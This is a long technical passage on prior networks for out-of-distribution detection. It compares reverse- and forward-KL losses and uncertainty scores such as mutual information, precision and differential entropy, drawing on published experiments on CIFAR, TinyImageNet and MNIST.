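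With ten classes and β = 100, the ideal precision is 110 where only ordinary inputs occur and 10 where only training outliers do. Where the two are equally dense, it is 60 with γ = 1 but only 19 with γ = 10. The precision does not depend on the class probabilities p(c | x), so a clear image and an ambiguous one get the same precision if they are equally typical of the ordinary data. Prior networks were meant to separate class ambiguity from atypicality in this way.

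The ideal precision depends on x only through w(x). If γ = 1 and both sources are equally common, w(x) is the probability that x came from the ordinary data. Other values of γ multiply the odds by a constant, which leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. The ideal precision is therefore a rescaled version of the output of a two-class classifier that separates ordinary data from outliers, and it gives the same AUROC as that classifier, whatever the values of β and γ.

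Several other detectors also learn to rank inputs as an in-or-out classifier would. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives what several outlier-trained methods would learn with unlimited data. One method trains the energy score directly to be low on ordinary inputs and high on training outliers, and the paper proves that its ideal ranking is that of an in-or-out classifier. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, an in-or-out classifier that shared its training with an ordinary classifier detected outliers about as well as the more elaborate methods. The paper does not analyse prior networks, but the formula for α_0 puts the reverse-KL loss in the same group.

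A Dirichlet output still differs from some of these methods in its class probabilities. Bitterwolf and colleagues analysed Outlier Exposure, which trains an ordinary classifier to give every class the same probability on training outliers. For a clear image with ten classes and w = 0.5, its ideal probability for the correct class is 0.55. The reverse-KL network gives 51/60, or 0.85, because it expresses most of the doubt by lowering the precision. Whether this is an advantage depends on the use. It keeps doubt about the source separate from doubt about the class, but someone who sees only the class probabilities would hardly notice that the image might be an outlier.

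β does matter for trained networks, which are not ideal. Shen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with losses of the reverse-KL type, using the equivalent of β = 10 to β = 10,000, and found that detection improved as β rose. Based on the formula, a fixed β may work less well when there are many classes. With β = 100, an ideal network gives an ordinary image eleven times the precision of an outlier if K = 10 (110 against 10), but only twice the precision if K = 100 (200 against 100). The highest possible class probability, (β + 1)/(β + K), also falls from 0.92 to 0.51. This need not lower accuracy, since the correct class still has the highest probability, but it leaves a smaller gap between ordinary inputs and outliers for the network to learn.

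The formula is also undefined where neither the ordinary data nor the training outliers have any density. There w(x) is zero divided by zero, and the network's output at x doesn't affect the loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues make the same point about in-or-out classifiers, so they recommend training outliers that cover the whole input space. For photographs, no dataset comes close. So on an input unlike both the ordinary data and the training outliers, the precision depends on how the network generalizes.

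### A second reason for reverse KL when there are many classes

In 2021, Malinin and Gales, working with Max Ryabinin, found another problem with forward KL, separate from conflicting labels. They were trying to distil an ensemble, which means training one network to reproduce the ensemble's average prediction and the spread of its members' predictions. For each input, they fitted a Dirichlet to the members' predictions and used it as the target, so conflicting labels could not have caused the problem.

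Ryabinin and colleagues report that training with forward KL still did not begin to converge on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, or on a translation task in which the network picks from 40,000 possible tokens. Training on the ensemble's predictions directly, without the fitted Dirichlet, failed in the same way. Training with reverse KL converged on both tasks, and its uncertainty estimates were competitive with those of the ensembles.

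They traced the failure to the gradients from unlikely classes. To illustrate this with the targets of the 2019 loss, suppose an untrained network outputs the flat Dirichlet for an ordinary image, and β = 100. The table compares the size of the gradient on the correct class's logit with the sum of the sizes for all the wrong classes.

| Loss | Classes | Correct class | All wrong classes together |
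|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 10 | 2.7 | 22 |
| Forward KL | 100 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Reverse KL | 10 | 154 | 95 |
| Reverse KL | 100 | 163 | 99 |

Under forward KL, the combined gradient for the wrong classes is 8 times that for the correct class with ten classes, and 15 times with a hundred. Most of the early training therefore goes into matching the probabilities of classes that hardly matter. Under reverse KL, the gradient for the correct class dominates by about the same margin whether there are ten classes or a hundred. This is consistent with the difficulties seen in 2019 on datasets with many classes, although that year's experiments did not separate this effect from the effect of conflicting labels.

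Ryabinin and colleagues also recommend adding 1 to the concentration parameters of both the model and the target. Otherwise the parameters can fall below 1, where the digamma and trigamma functions change very quickly. The slope of −17.5 in the earlier table comes from that region. The 2019 prior network does not add 1, whereas the evidential networks of Sensoy and colleagues compute each parameter as evidence plus 1.

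Later papers still use the reverse direction. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) describes reverse KL to a fitted Dirichlet as the remedy when there are many classes. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) and *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* both build their losses on a divergence with the model's Dirichlet as its first argument.

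### Three overlapping clusters

Malinin and Gales first compared the two losses on the artificial dataset that had exposed the fault in forward KL. The dataset has three overlapping clusters inside a shell of training outliers. Both networks used β = 100 and γ = 1.

After reverse-KL training, the estimated data uncertainty was highest where the clusters overlap, and mutual information was low inside the data and high outside it, as intended. Forward-KL training had got both wrong. For a point where all three classes are equally likely, the formula gives α = (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), a sharp Dirichlet at the centre, which is consistent with the plots.

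Under the reverse-KL loss, differential entropy was still higher outside the data than inside, as under forward KL, but it now also varied with the structure of the classes within the data. Malinin and Gales concluded that under the new loss it measures total uncertainty, including data uncertainty. The reason can be seen in the outlier term, which is minus the differential entropy up to a constant. The corner and centre shapes have the same precision, but the term is 6.50 for the corner and 2.73 for the centre, so differential entropy is higher for the centre, which corresponds to an ambiguous input.

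The test confirms that networks can learn what the mathematics predicts, at least under favourable conditions. Malinin and Gales present the results as plots and give no detection scores. The dataset is simple enough for a shell of outliers to enclose the ordinary data completely, so the network trains on outliers in every direction, which is not possible with images.

### Accuracy on image datasets

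For the image experiments, Malinin and Gales used VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, with its fully connected layers cut to 2,048 units. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and combined the five ordinary classifiers into an ensemble for comparison. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model misclassified, averaged over the five runs.

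| Dataset | Ordinary network | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | – | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 41.7 | – | 40.3 | 36.9 |

Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence roughly halved the error rate on CIFAR-10, from 14.7% to 7.5%. The two prior networks had the same architecture, targets and training outliers, though the learning rate was a hundred times lower for reverse KL. The difference is far larger than the variation between runs (about ±0.4 points, two standard deviations). It also fits the form of the losses, since only the reverse-KL loss contains a heavily weighted cross-entropy.

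The smaller advantage over ordinary networks is harder to interpret. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 it is within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 it is 2.3 points, but the prior network was also trained on TinyImageNet images as outliers, which may have helped it learn better features. The result on TinyImageNet is easier to interpret, because Malinin and Gales used no outliers there and the error rate still fell by 1.4 points. The ensemble was more accurate than the prior network on every dataset except MNIST, where they tied. So the reverse-KL loss at least does not reduce accuracy compared with ordinary training, and it works with 200 classes.

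### Detection with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data

The detection experiment uses the same datasets as in 2018, again with CIFAR-100 as the training outliers. Malinin and Gales scored every input by mutual information. The table gives the mean AUROC over five runs, in per cent, ± two standard deviations. There is only one ensemble, so its result has no ± value.

| Test outliers | Ensemble of five | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
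|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 89.5 | 97.8 ± 1.1 | 98.2 ± 1.1 |
| LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 ± 1.7 | 95.7 ± 0.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 95.7 ± 0.7 |

Reverse KL has the highest average on SVHN, LSUN and TinyImageNet. Its lead over forward KL is well within the variation between runs on SVHN, but the leads of 4.1 points on LSUN and 3.3 on TinyImageNet are too large to be chance. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, the results depended much more on which outliers the network was given.

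The choice of score probably accounts for part of the lead. Forward KL distorts mutual information on ambiguous inputs but affects differential entropy much less. The 2018 forward-KL network used differential entropy as its score and cross-entropy as an auxiliary loss. The reverse-KL network is 0.3 points behind it on SVHN and 1.1 points ahead on the other two datasets. The comparison is rough because the targets and training schedules differed, but it suggests that the new loss mainly repaired accuracy and made mutual information usable, and that differential entropy and the auxiliary loss had already achieved most of the detection performance.

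The ensemble is a weak baseline here. As in 2018, only the prior networks were trained on outliers, so the comparison cannot show how much the Dirichlet output contributes. The ensemble's 89.5% on SVHN is also low for the method. Mukhoti and colleagues later got 97.7% with five networks.

Referees raised similar concerns when Malinin and Gales submitted the paper to NeurIPS. One pointed out that its error rate of 8.0% on CIFAR-10 was twice that of a standard wide residual network, and asked why they had compared their detector only with their own versions of other methods when published figures were available. After reading their reply, the referee still thought the paper needed stronger experiments. The conference accepted it anyway, because the area chair thought that the argument for reverse KL was significant and that practitioners could easily try the idea, even though the evaluation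 needed improvement.

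## Turning the predicted distribution into an outlier score

A prior network outputs K concentration parameters, but a detector compares a single number with a threshold. Researchers mostly choose among six scores, which give similar results on many inputs but can give very different results on ambiguous ones. The best score depends on the training loss.

### Scores for total uncertainty

Maximum probability and predictive entropy use only the mean probabilities m_c = α_c/α_0, so any softmax classifier can supply them:

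Maximum probability = max_c m_c

Predictive entropy = −Σ_c m_c ln m_c

A low maximum probability or a high entropy suggests an outlier. Entropy runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. Unlike maximum probability, it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

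Malinin and Gales class both as measures of total uncertainty, because neither can separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty.

Total uncertainty is the right measure for finding ordinary inputs that the network has misclassified, which is a different task from detecting outliers. On clean MNIST digits, maximum probability detected the 2018 prior network's mistakes with an AUROC of 99.0%, compared with 92.9% for differential entropy.

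### Scores for spread

The other four scores depend on how widely the Dirichlet spreads its mass over the simplex. Mutual information (MI) is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of a probability vector π drawn from the Dirichlet. That average has an exact formula. Multiplying the Dirichlet's density by π_c gives, up to a constant, another Dirichlet whose parameter for class c is larger by 1, so the average of π_c ln π_c is m_c[ψ(α_c + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1)]. Therefore

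MI = Σ_c m_c [ψ(α_c + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1) − ln m_c]

MI also equals the average KL divergence from a drawn vector to the mean. It is close to zero when the draws nearly coincide, and it never exceeds the predictive entropy.

Precision, α_0, is the simplest measure of spread, and a low value suggests an outlier.

Expected pairwise KL is the average KL divergence between two vectors drawn independently from the same Dirichlet. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, take its formula from Malinin's doctoral thesis. It follows in two steps from the averages already given:

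Pairwise KL = Σ_c m_c { [ψ(α_c + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1)] − [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α_0)] } = Σ_c m_c (1/α_c − 1/α_0) = (K − 1)/α_0

The middle step uses ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x, and the last step uses m_c/α_c = 1/α_0. Since K is the same for every input, pairwise KL rises exactly when precision falls, so the two scores rank all inputs identically and have the same AUROC.

Differential entropy is the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself:

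h = Σ_c ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(α_0) − Σ_c (α_c − 1)[ψ(α_c) − ψ(α_0)]

Its highest value is −ln Γ(K), which only the flat Dirichlet reaches.

### How the scores respond to precision and to the mean

The table gives the spread scores for three classes with equal parameters. Maximum probability and predictive entropy are the same in every row.

| α | Precision | MI | Pairwise KL | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
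| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 0.033 | 0.067 | −2.27 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 9 | 0.103 | 0.22 | −1.22 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.265 | 0.67 | −0.69 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.844 | 6.7 | −13.0 |

As precision falls from 30 to 3, all the scores rise. When precision falls below 3, the value for the flat distribution, MI and pairwise KL keep rising, but differential entropy drops to −13.0, far below its value for (10, 10, 10). A detector that uses differential entropy would therefore rank the last row as the least outlying of the four.

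MI rises as the precision approaches zero because the draws move into the corners of the simplex. Each draw then puts almost all its probability on one class, but that class varies from draw to draw. The average entropy of a draw therefore approaches zero, and MI approaches the entropy of the mean, here 1.10. The MI of the flat Dirichlet is only about a quarter of that limit. With K classes it equals ln K − (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K), which stays below 0.43 for any K.

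MI also depends on the mean, especially when some α_c are small. When every α_c is large, MI is close to (K − 1)/(2α_0), half the pairwise KL, and the mean hardly matters. Nandy and colleagues compare Dirichlet distributions with parameters (0.01, 0.01, 101.98) and (34, 34, 34). Both have a precision of 102, but MI is 0.0008 for the first and 0.0097 for the second. Their differential entropies differ even more, at −199.1 and −3.45.

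The mean can also cause MI to rank two inputs in the opposite order from precision. The Dirichlet (0.28, 0.01, 0.01) has a precision of 0.3, a tenth of the flat Dirichlet's, so precision and pairwise KL rank it as far more outlying. But its MI is only 0.24, slightly below the flat Dirichlet's 0.265, because MI cannot exceed the entropy of the mean, which is low when the mean is this lopsided.

### From differential entropy to mutual information

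In 2018 Malinin and Gales recommended differential entropy for outlier detection. The choice of measure had made little difference on clean images, so they also tested with noise added to the MNIST digits to make the classes less distinct.

They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the inputs during both training and testing. The pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the standard deviation of the noise was larger than their whole range. The test outliers came from OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The training outliers were synthetic images from a factor analysis model, a simple statistical model of the digits, with increased variance.

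| Model and score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Dropout, MI | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Prior network, MI | 99.5 | 22.3 |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 100.0 | 99.8 |

An AUROC of 22.3% means that the ordinary digit got the higher outlier score in about 78% of pairs. Forward KL, the loss used here, pushes the precision on ambiguous inputs below the flat value. At such low precision, MI is high and differential entropy is low. Differential entropy worked here partly because this drop offset the fault in the loss.

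The 2019 reverse-KL loss removed that fault, and Malinin and Gales switched to MI. They wrote that it was less clear how differential entropy should behave than the other scores, and they now interpreted it as a measure of total uncertainty. For images, they reported detection results only for MI, so it remained unclear whether MI was the best score for the new loss.

### All the scores on the same networks

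Nandy and colleagues filled that gap in 2020. They trained VGG-16 networks on three datasets, with these training outliers:

| Ordinary data | Classes | Training outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 images from CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 25,000 random images from ImageNet |

For the prior networks they used the settings of the 2019 paper. The targets on ordinary images were 100 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others, and the targets on outliers were 1 for every class. They trained each model three times and tested it on several outlier datasets, including Textures, a set of close-up photographs of surfaces. The next table gives some of their mean AUROCs, in per cent. Pairwise KL would have the same figures as precision.

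| Loss | Ordinary data | Test outliers | Maximum probability | Entropy | MI | Precision | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 92.8 | 93.0 | 73.3 | 71.3 | 93.7 |
| Forward | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.5 | 93.7 | 72.6 | 70.6 | 94.9 |
| Forward | CIFAR-10 | Textures | 98.3 | 98.4 | 68.2 | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| Reverse | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
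| Reverse | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Reverse | CIFAR-10 | Textures | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Reverse | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 81.2 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| Reverse | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 86.7 | 87.9 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Reverse | CIFAR-100 | Textures | 73.7 | 75.3 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| Reverse | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 82.8 | 81.9 | 85.6 |
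| Reverse | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| Reverse | TinyImageNet | Textures | 90.9 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 92.6 |

Under forward KL, MI scores 20 to 30 points below differential entropy, and precision scores lower still. The noisy digits showed the same pattern, but these images are ordinary photographs with no added noise. With the same loss, the same training outliers and nominally the same settings, Malinin and Gales got 92.4% with MI on TinyImageNet in 2019, while Nandy and colleagues got 73.3%. How much forward KL harms MI therefore seems to depend on training details that neither paper identifies.

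Under reverse KL, the advantage of MI over maximum probability depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, MI is better by at most 0.6 points on any of the five outlier sets. On CIFAR-100, its lead is 2.1 to 3.2 points, well outside the variation between runs. Its lead over predictive entropy, which takes just as little compute, is half as large.

On TinyImageNet, MI trails maximum probability by 2.6 points with CIFAR-10 as the outliers and by 1.7 points with CIFAR-100, and it trails differential entropy by 1.4 points with Textures. Individual runs varied by about as much (the standard deviation of MI was 1.4 points on both CIFAR datasets), so three runs are too few to rank the measures reliably. On the other three outlier sets, every score was close to 99% or above.

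The number of classes may be part of the reason, because the relative gap between the target precisions narrows as classes are added. With 200 classes, the target precision for an ordinary image is only 1.5 times that for an outlier (299 against 200), and errors in a trained network's output can easily obscure this difference. The targets for maximum probability are still far apart, at 0.33 for an ordinary image and 0.005 for an outlier.

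The training outliers are another possible reason. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so some of the random ImageNet images used as outliers probably show classes that the network is trained to recognize. The loss would then train the network to predict a flat Dirichlet for those images and a sharp one for similar in-distribution images.

Nandy and colleagues also used the scores to detect misclassified ordinary images. The reverse-KL networks' MI detected these mistakes with an AUROC of 88.7% on CIFAR-10, 73.5% on CIFAR-100 and 72.2% on TinyImageNet. Maximum probability did better on all three (89.6%, 79.3% and 81.9%). MI was clearly not independent of data uncertainty, since a score that responded only to unfamiliarity should be of little use for finding mistakes that come from overlapping classes. However, overlapping classes need not explain the whole effect, because a network's mistakes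 may also fall on unusual images.

In the same experiments, Nandy and colleagues also trained an ordinary softmax classifier with Outlier Exposure on the same training outliers, a comparison that the earlier prior network papers lacked. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, this classifier's maximum probability detected TinyImageNet with an AUROC of 89.5% and LSUN with 92.2%. The reverse-KL network's best score reached 83.8% and 89.3%, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate (71.6% and 71.1%). So on CIFAR-100, MI was a better outlier score than maximum probability for the reverse-KL network, but the softmax classifier trained on the same outliers detected them better than the reverse-KL network did with either score.

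### Setting a threshold

AUROC compares scores without fixing a threshold, but a working detector needs one. The usual way to set it requires only ordinary data:

1. Set aside ordinary inputs that the network did not see in training. Training images are unsuitable because the network may be more certain about images it has already fitted.
2. Compute the chosen score for each of them.
3. Pick an acceptable rate of false alarms, say 5%, and place the threshold so that this share of the inputs falls on the outlier side. For MI this is the 95th percentile. For precision it is the 5th, because low values are the suspicious ones.

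The detector will then flag about 5% of future ordinary inputs if they come from the same source. The estimate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 held-out inputs and 2.2 points with 100.

This procedure controls false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many outliers the detector will catch, because that depends on the outliers. A developer who has examples of both normal inputs and outliers can choose a threshold that balances false alarms against misses. In their 2019 tests on deliberately altered images, Malinin and Gales used the threshold at which the false-alarm rate equaled the miss rate. But a threshold tuned on one kind of outlier may not suit another.

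This step is needed even when AUROC is good, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Precision and pairwise KL always have the same AUROC, but with ten classes, a threshold of 20 on precision corresponds to 0.45 on pairwise KL. Nandy and colleagues also point out that AUROC doesn't measure how far apart the scores of ordinary inputs and outliers are.

AUROC also doesn't determine how well a detector works at a given threshold. For example, two detectors can both have an AUROC of 95%. Detector A ranks 95% of outliers above every ordinary input and the other 5% below all of them. Detector B ranks all outliers above 95% of ordinary inputs but below the remaining 5%. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary inputs, A catches 95% of the outliers and B catches none.

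The share of outliers in the incoming data matters too. Suppose a detector catches 95% of outliers and flags 5% of ordinary inputs, and one input in a thousand is an outlier. Then only about 2% of flagged inputs are outliers.

Reading a threshold off the targets, without held-out data, would work only if trained networks reached those targets on both ordinary and unfamiliar inputs. The threshold could then be a precision of 60, for example, halfway between the ideal values of 110 and 10.

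### The dispute over mutual information

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes splitting total uncertainty into expected entropy and MI as standard for detecting outliers and for choosing which data to label next. Other researchers have recently questioned whether MI isolates knowledge uncertainty. They mostly studied ensembles and dropout, so their objections apply only partly to prior networks.

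*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarizes a 2023 analysis by Wimmer and colleagues, in which MI lacks several properties that a measure of knowledge uncertainty ought to have. MI is not at its maximum under complete ignorance, and it changes when a distribution moves across the simplex without changing its spread. The formulas above support the first point if the flat Dirichlet represents complete ignorance, since its MI is 0.265, compared with 0.844 at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

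When a distribution spreads out around a fixed mean, MI as defined here cannot fall, because the entropy of the mean stays the same and the average entropy of the draws can only decrease. The summary's further objection, that MI fails to rise in this case, therefore does not hold for this definition.

*An Isotropic Approach* uses variance instead of entropy. For each class, it takes the variance of the predicted probability as the knowledge part. For a Dirichlet this makes less difference than one might expect. Summed over the classes, the variance is

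Σ_c m_c(1 − m_c)/(α_0 + 1)

This also depends on the mean and keeps rising as the concentration parameters fall below the flat value of 1, from 0.17 at (1, 1, 1) to 0.51 at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) avoids the argument over properties by deriving the measures from a loss function. The logarithmic loss leads to MI and the squared-error loss to the variance, so choosing between the measures means deciding which errors matter. The derivation also produces a third term, the discrepancy between the model's predictions and reality, so a network can have low MI on an outlier and still be badly wrong. Nobody can compute this term without knowing the true label probabilities.

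Alamri and colleagues cite both sides of a disagreement over whether dividing uncertainty into data and knowledge uncertainty is meaningful. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) question the division, while Sale and colleagues (2026) defend it and attribute its apparent failures to particular mathematical frameworks.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* argues that MI cannot measure knowledge uncertainty if that means the part that more training data removes. In its example, the model must predict a label at a location where it has no training data, and MI stays at its maximum of ln 2 however much data arrives from elsewhere.

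This suits outlier detection, which needs high scores where there is no data. The paper also proves a more worrying result about ensembles, that in some training regimes the networks' disagreement shrinks to zero even though the true MI remains positive. A prior network does not rely on this disagreement, because its loss sets the spread directly, but only for inputs like those it was trained on.

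Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, find that using a small number of predictions can limit how high MI can be for a given total uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble of two networks predicts two classes, and one network is certain of the first class while the other gives it 90%. The total uncertainty is 0.199, of which 0.163 is data uncertainty and only 0.036 is MI, and no other pair of predictions with the same total has a higher MI. With N predictions, this restriction applies only where the data uncertainty is at most (ln 2)/N. Christensen and colleagues prove this for two classes and support it with simulations for more.

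This limit does not affect a prior network, because its formula for MI averages over the whole Dirichlet, as if N were infinite. Christensen and colleagues report detection results that are harder to dismiss. They held out three classes each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST as outliers and trained ensembles and dropout models of increasing size on the rest. The average entropy of the individual predictions, supposedly a measure of data uncertainty, often detected the held-out classes better than MI did. In the largest models, MI made up only about 20% of total uncertainty.

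*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges that MI has drawbacks and that the two kinds of uncertainty are often hard to separate, but still uses MI because it is widely used, has a strong conceptual basis and works in practice. For reverse-KL prior networks, the evidence that it works is mixed, since MI helped on CIFAR-100 but not on TinyImageNet. Using plain precision instead does not solve this, because it was at most 0.1 points ahead of MI in those tests and up to 0.9 points behind on TinyImageNet.

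## The 2020 dispute over the flat target

In 2020, Nandy and colleagues compared the scores while arguing that reverse KL still makes the predicted Dirichlets for ambiguous in-distribution inputs too flat, so that these inputs resemble outliers. They proposed training for outlier precisions far below K, the precision of the flat Dirichlet. Their argument does not hold at the optimum of the reverse-KL loss, but there are other reasons to doubt that the flat Dirichlet is the best target.

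### The objection

At a point x where labels conflict, the average reverse-KL loss is

β Σ_c P(c | x) [ψ(α_0) − ψ(α_c)] − h(α) + constant

where h is the differential entropy. For a clear image, the entire weight β pulls on one class. Where classes overlap, the label shares divide β among several classes, and each gets a smaller concentration parameter. Nandy and colleagues concluded that the Dirichlet for such an input is flatter, and therefore easy to confuse with the flat one meant for outliers.

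Their illustration was the pair (0.01, 0.01, 101.98) and (34, 34, 34), which have the same precision but very different spreads.

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) presents the objection as a settled result, stating that the paper "analytically showed" that, where data uncertainty is high, the Dirichlet is often flatter for wrong predictions than for correct ones.

### The same inputs at the optimum

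The division of β is real, but the parts still add up to β. With three classes and β = 100, the loss has its minimum at these outputs:

| Input | Best output | Precision | MI | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | (101, 1, 1) | 103 | 0.0082 | −7.27 |
| Two-way tie | (51, 51, 1) | 103 | 0.0089 | −5.24 |
| Three-way tie | (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | 103 | 0.0096 | −3.46 |
| Training outlier | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.265 | −0.69 |

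Ambiguity leaves the precision unchanged and barely changes MI. The three-way tie has an MI only 0.0014 higher than the clear input, while the outlier's is more than 0.25 higher than both. The same pattern holds with ten classes, where MI is 0.035 for a clear image, 0.040 for a ten-way tie and 0.37 for an outlier. So the overlap does not follow from the derivation alone.

The objection has more force against differential entropy, where the three-way tie lies more than halfway from the clear input to the outlier, but an ideal network would still give the tie and the outlier different values. The illustration's pair of Dirichlets also exaggerates the contrast, because it uses a parameter of 0.01, while the lowest target in the 2019 loss on ordinary data is 1. Under that loss's targets, a clear input has a differential entropy of −7.27, compared with −199 in the illustration.

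One of the paper's referees made much the same criticism. The referee wrote that the analysis did not "deterministically" imply indistinguishable outputs, and that the illustration did not come from optimizing the loss. It showed only that Dirichlets of equal precision can have different spreads, which was already obvious. The referee asked Nandy and colleagues to demonstrate the problem in a reverse-KL network trained on their own artificial data. The artificial experiment of Malinin and Gales points the other way, since MI stayed low where their three clusters overlapped. (The referee wrote after the rebuttal that it had dealt with the most important weaknesses.)

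Near the optimum, the same small change in the logarithm of the precision raises the loss by about a fifth less for a three-way tie than for a clear input. This slightly favours the objection, because the loss constrains the precision of ambiguous inputs less tightly, but the effect seems too weak to bring that precision near the flat value.

### What trained networks do

The pattern that worried Nandy and colleagues does appear in trained networks, however. Their reverse-KL networks tended to have lower precision on test images that they misclassified, and MI detected those errors with an AUROC between 72% and 89%. The MI figures alone would not be enough to show that precision was lower, because a tie has slightly higher MI than a clear input even at equal precision.

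Class overlap is only one possible cause. A misclassified image may be unusual, in which case low precision is the right output, or it may look like one of the training outliers. The outliers for the CIFAR-10 network come from CIFAR-100, which includes wolves and pickup trucks, while CIFAR-10 includes dogs and trucks. If a dog image could equally well have come from the wolf pictures, its ideal precision falls from 110 to 60 when γ = 1, even if no other CIFAR-10 class is plausible. Misclassification tables cannot separate these causes, because they show whether the network was right but not whether the label was ambiguous.

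### Other reasons to go below the flat value

A better argument for a lower target is that a flat Dirichlet counts most of an outlier's uncertainty as data uncertainty, although the uncertainty should be attributed to the input's unfamiliarity. With three classes, data uncertainty makes up 76% of the total and MI only 24%. With ten classes, data uncertainty makes up 84%. A three-class target of (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) raises MI to 1.07, or 97% of the total.

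The other argument is that the target precisions for ordinary images and outliers are too close when there are many classes. With 200 classes, the target for an ordinary image is only 1.5 times that for an outlier. If every outlier parameter were 0.1, the ratio would grow to 15, and a trained network could make much larger errors without confusing the two. Raising β would also increase the ratio, and Shen and colleagues found that a higher β helped, so the argument supports a larger ratio more than it supports any particular target for outliers.

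The meaning of a Dirichlet with concentration parameters below the flat value of 1 is less clear. A typical draw from it puts almost all the probability on one class. Neither this Dirichlet nor the flat one literally describes the truth when a digit classifier is shown a photograph of a shoe, because both assume that one of the digits is correct.

### Cross-entropy and a sigmoid regularizer

Nandy and colleagues dropped the KL divergence altogether. Their loss uses cross-entropy to set the class probabilities and a separate term, the regularizer, to raise or lower the concentration parameters:

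L_in = −ln p(y | x) − (λ_in/K) Σ_c σ(z_c)

L_out = −(1/K) Σ_c ln p(c | x) − (λ_out/K) Σ_c σ(z_c)

The first line applies to ordinary data and the second to training outliers. The total loss is the average of L_in plus γ times the average of L_out. The cross-entropy in the second line is smallest when all classes are equally likely. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any logit to a value between 0 and 1.

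Since α_c = exp(z_c), the sigmoid of a logit is σ(z_c) = α_c/(1 + α_c). The table shows how it varies with the concentration parameter α_c. The slope is the change in σ(z_c) per unit of logit, so it determines how strongly the regularizer acts on the logit.

| α_c | Logit | σ(z_c) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
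| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On ordinary data the weight λ_in is positive, so the regularizer rewards large logits and raises the precision, while cross-entropy favours the correct class. On outliers λ_out is negative, so the regularizer penalizes large logits and lowers them all together, while cross-entropy keeps them equal. The regularizer's gradient is largest when the logits are 0, where the Dirichlet is flat, so the logits continue below 0. The Dirichlet parameters then fall below 1, which moves the mass to the corners and edges of the simplex.

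L_out keeps falling towards ln K as the logits go to minus infinity, so training keeps lowering the precision, though more slowly as the gradient shrinks. The final precision therefore depends on λ_out, the length of training and anything else that restrains the weights. A KL loss, by contrast, has a definite target, whether or not that is an advantage.

Nandy and colleagues tested both a positive and a negative λ_out. A positive value raises the precision on outliers. Combined with equal class probabilities, this pushes the output towards a sharp Dirichlet at the centre, which is also the desired output for an ambiguous input. The positive version must therefore rely heavily on the class probabilities to flag outliers. One referee thought the whole method was closer to Outlier Exposure with a regularizer on the logits than to a prior network.

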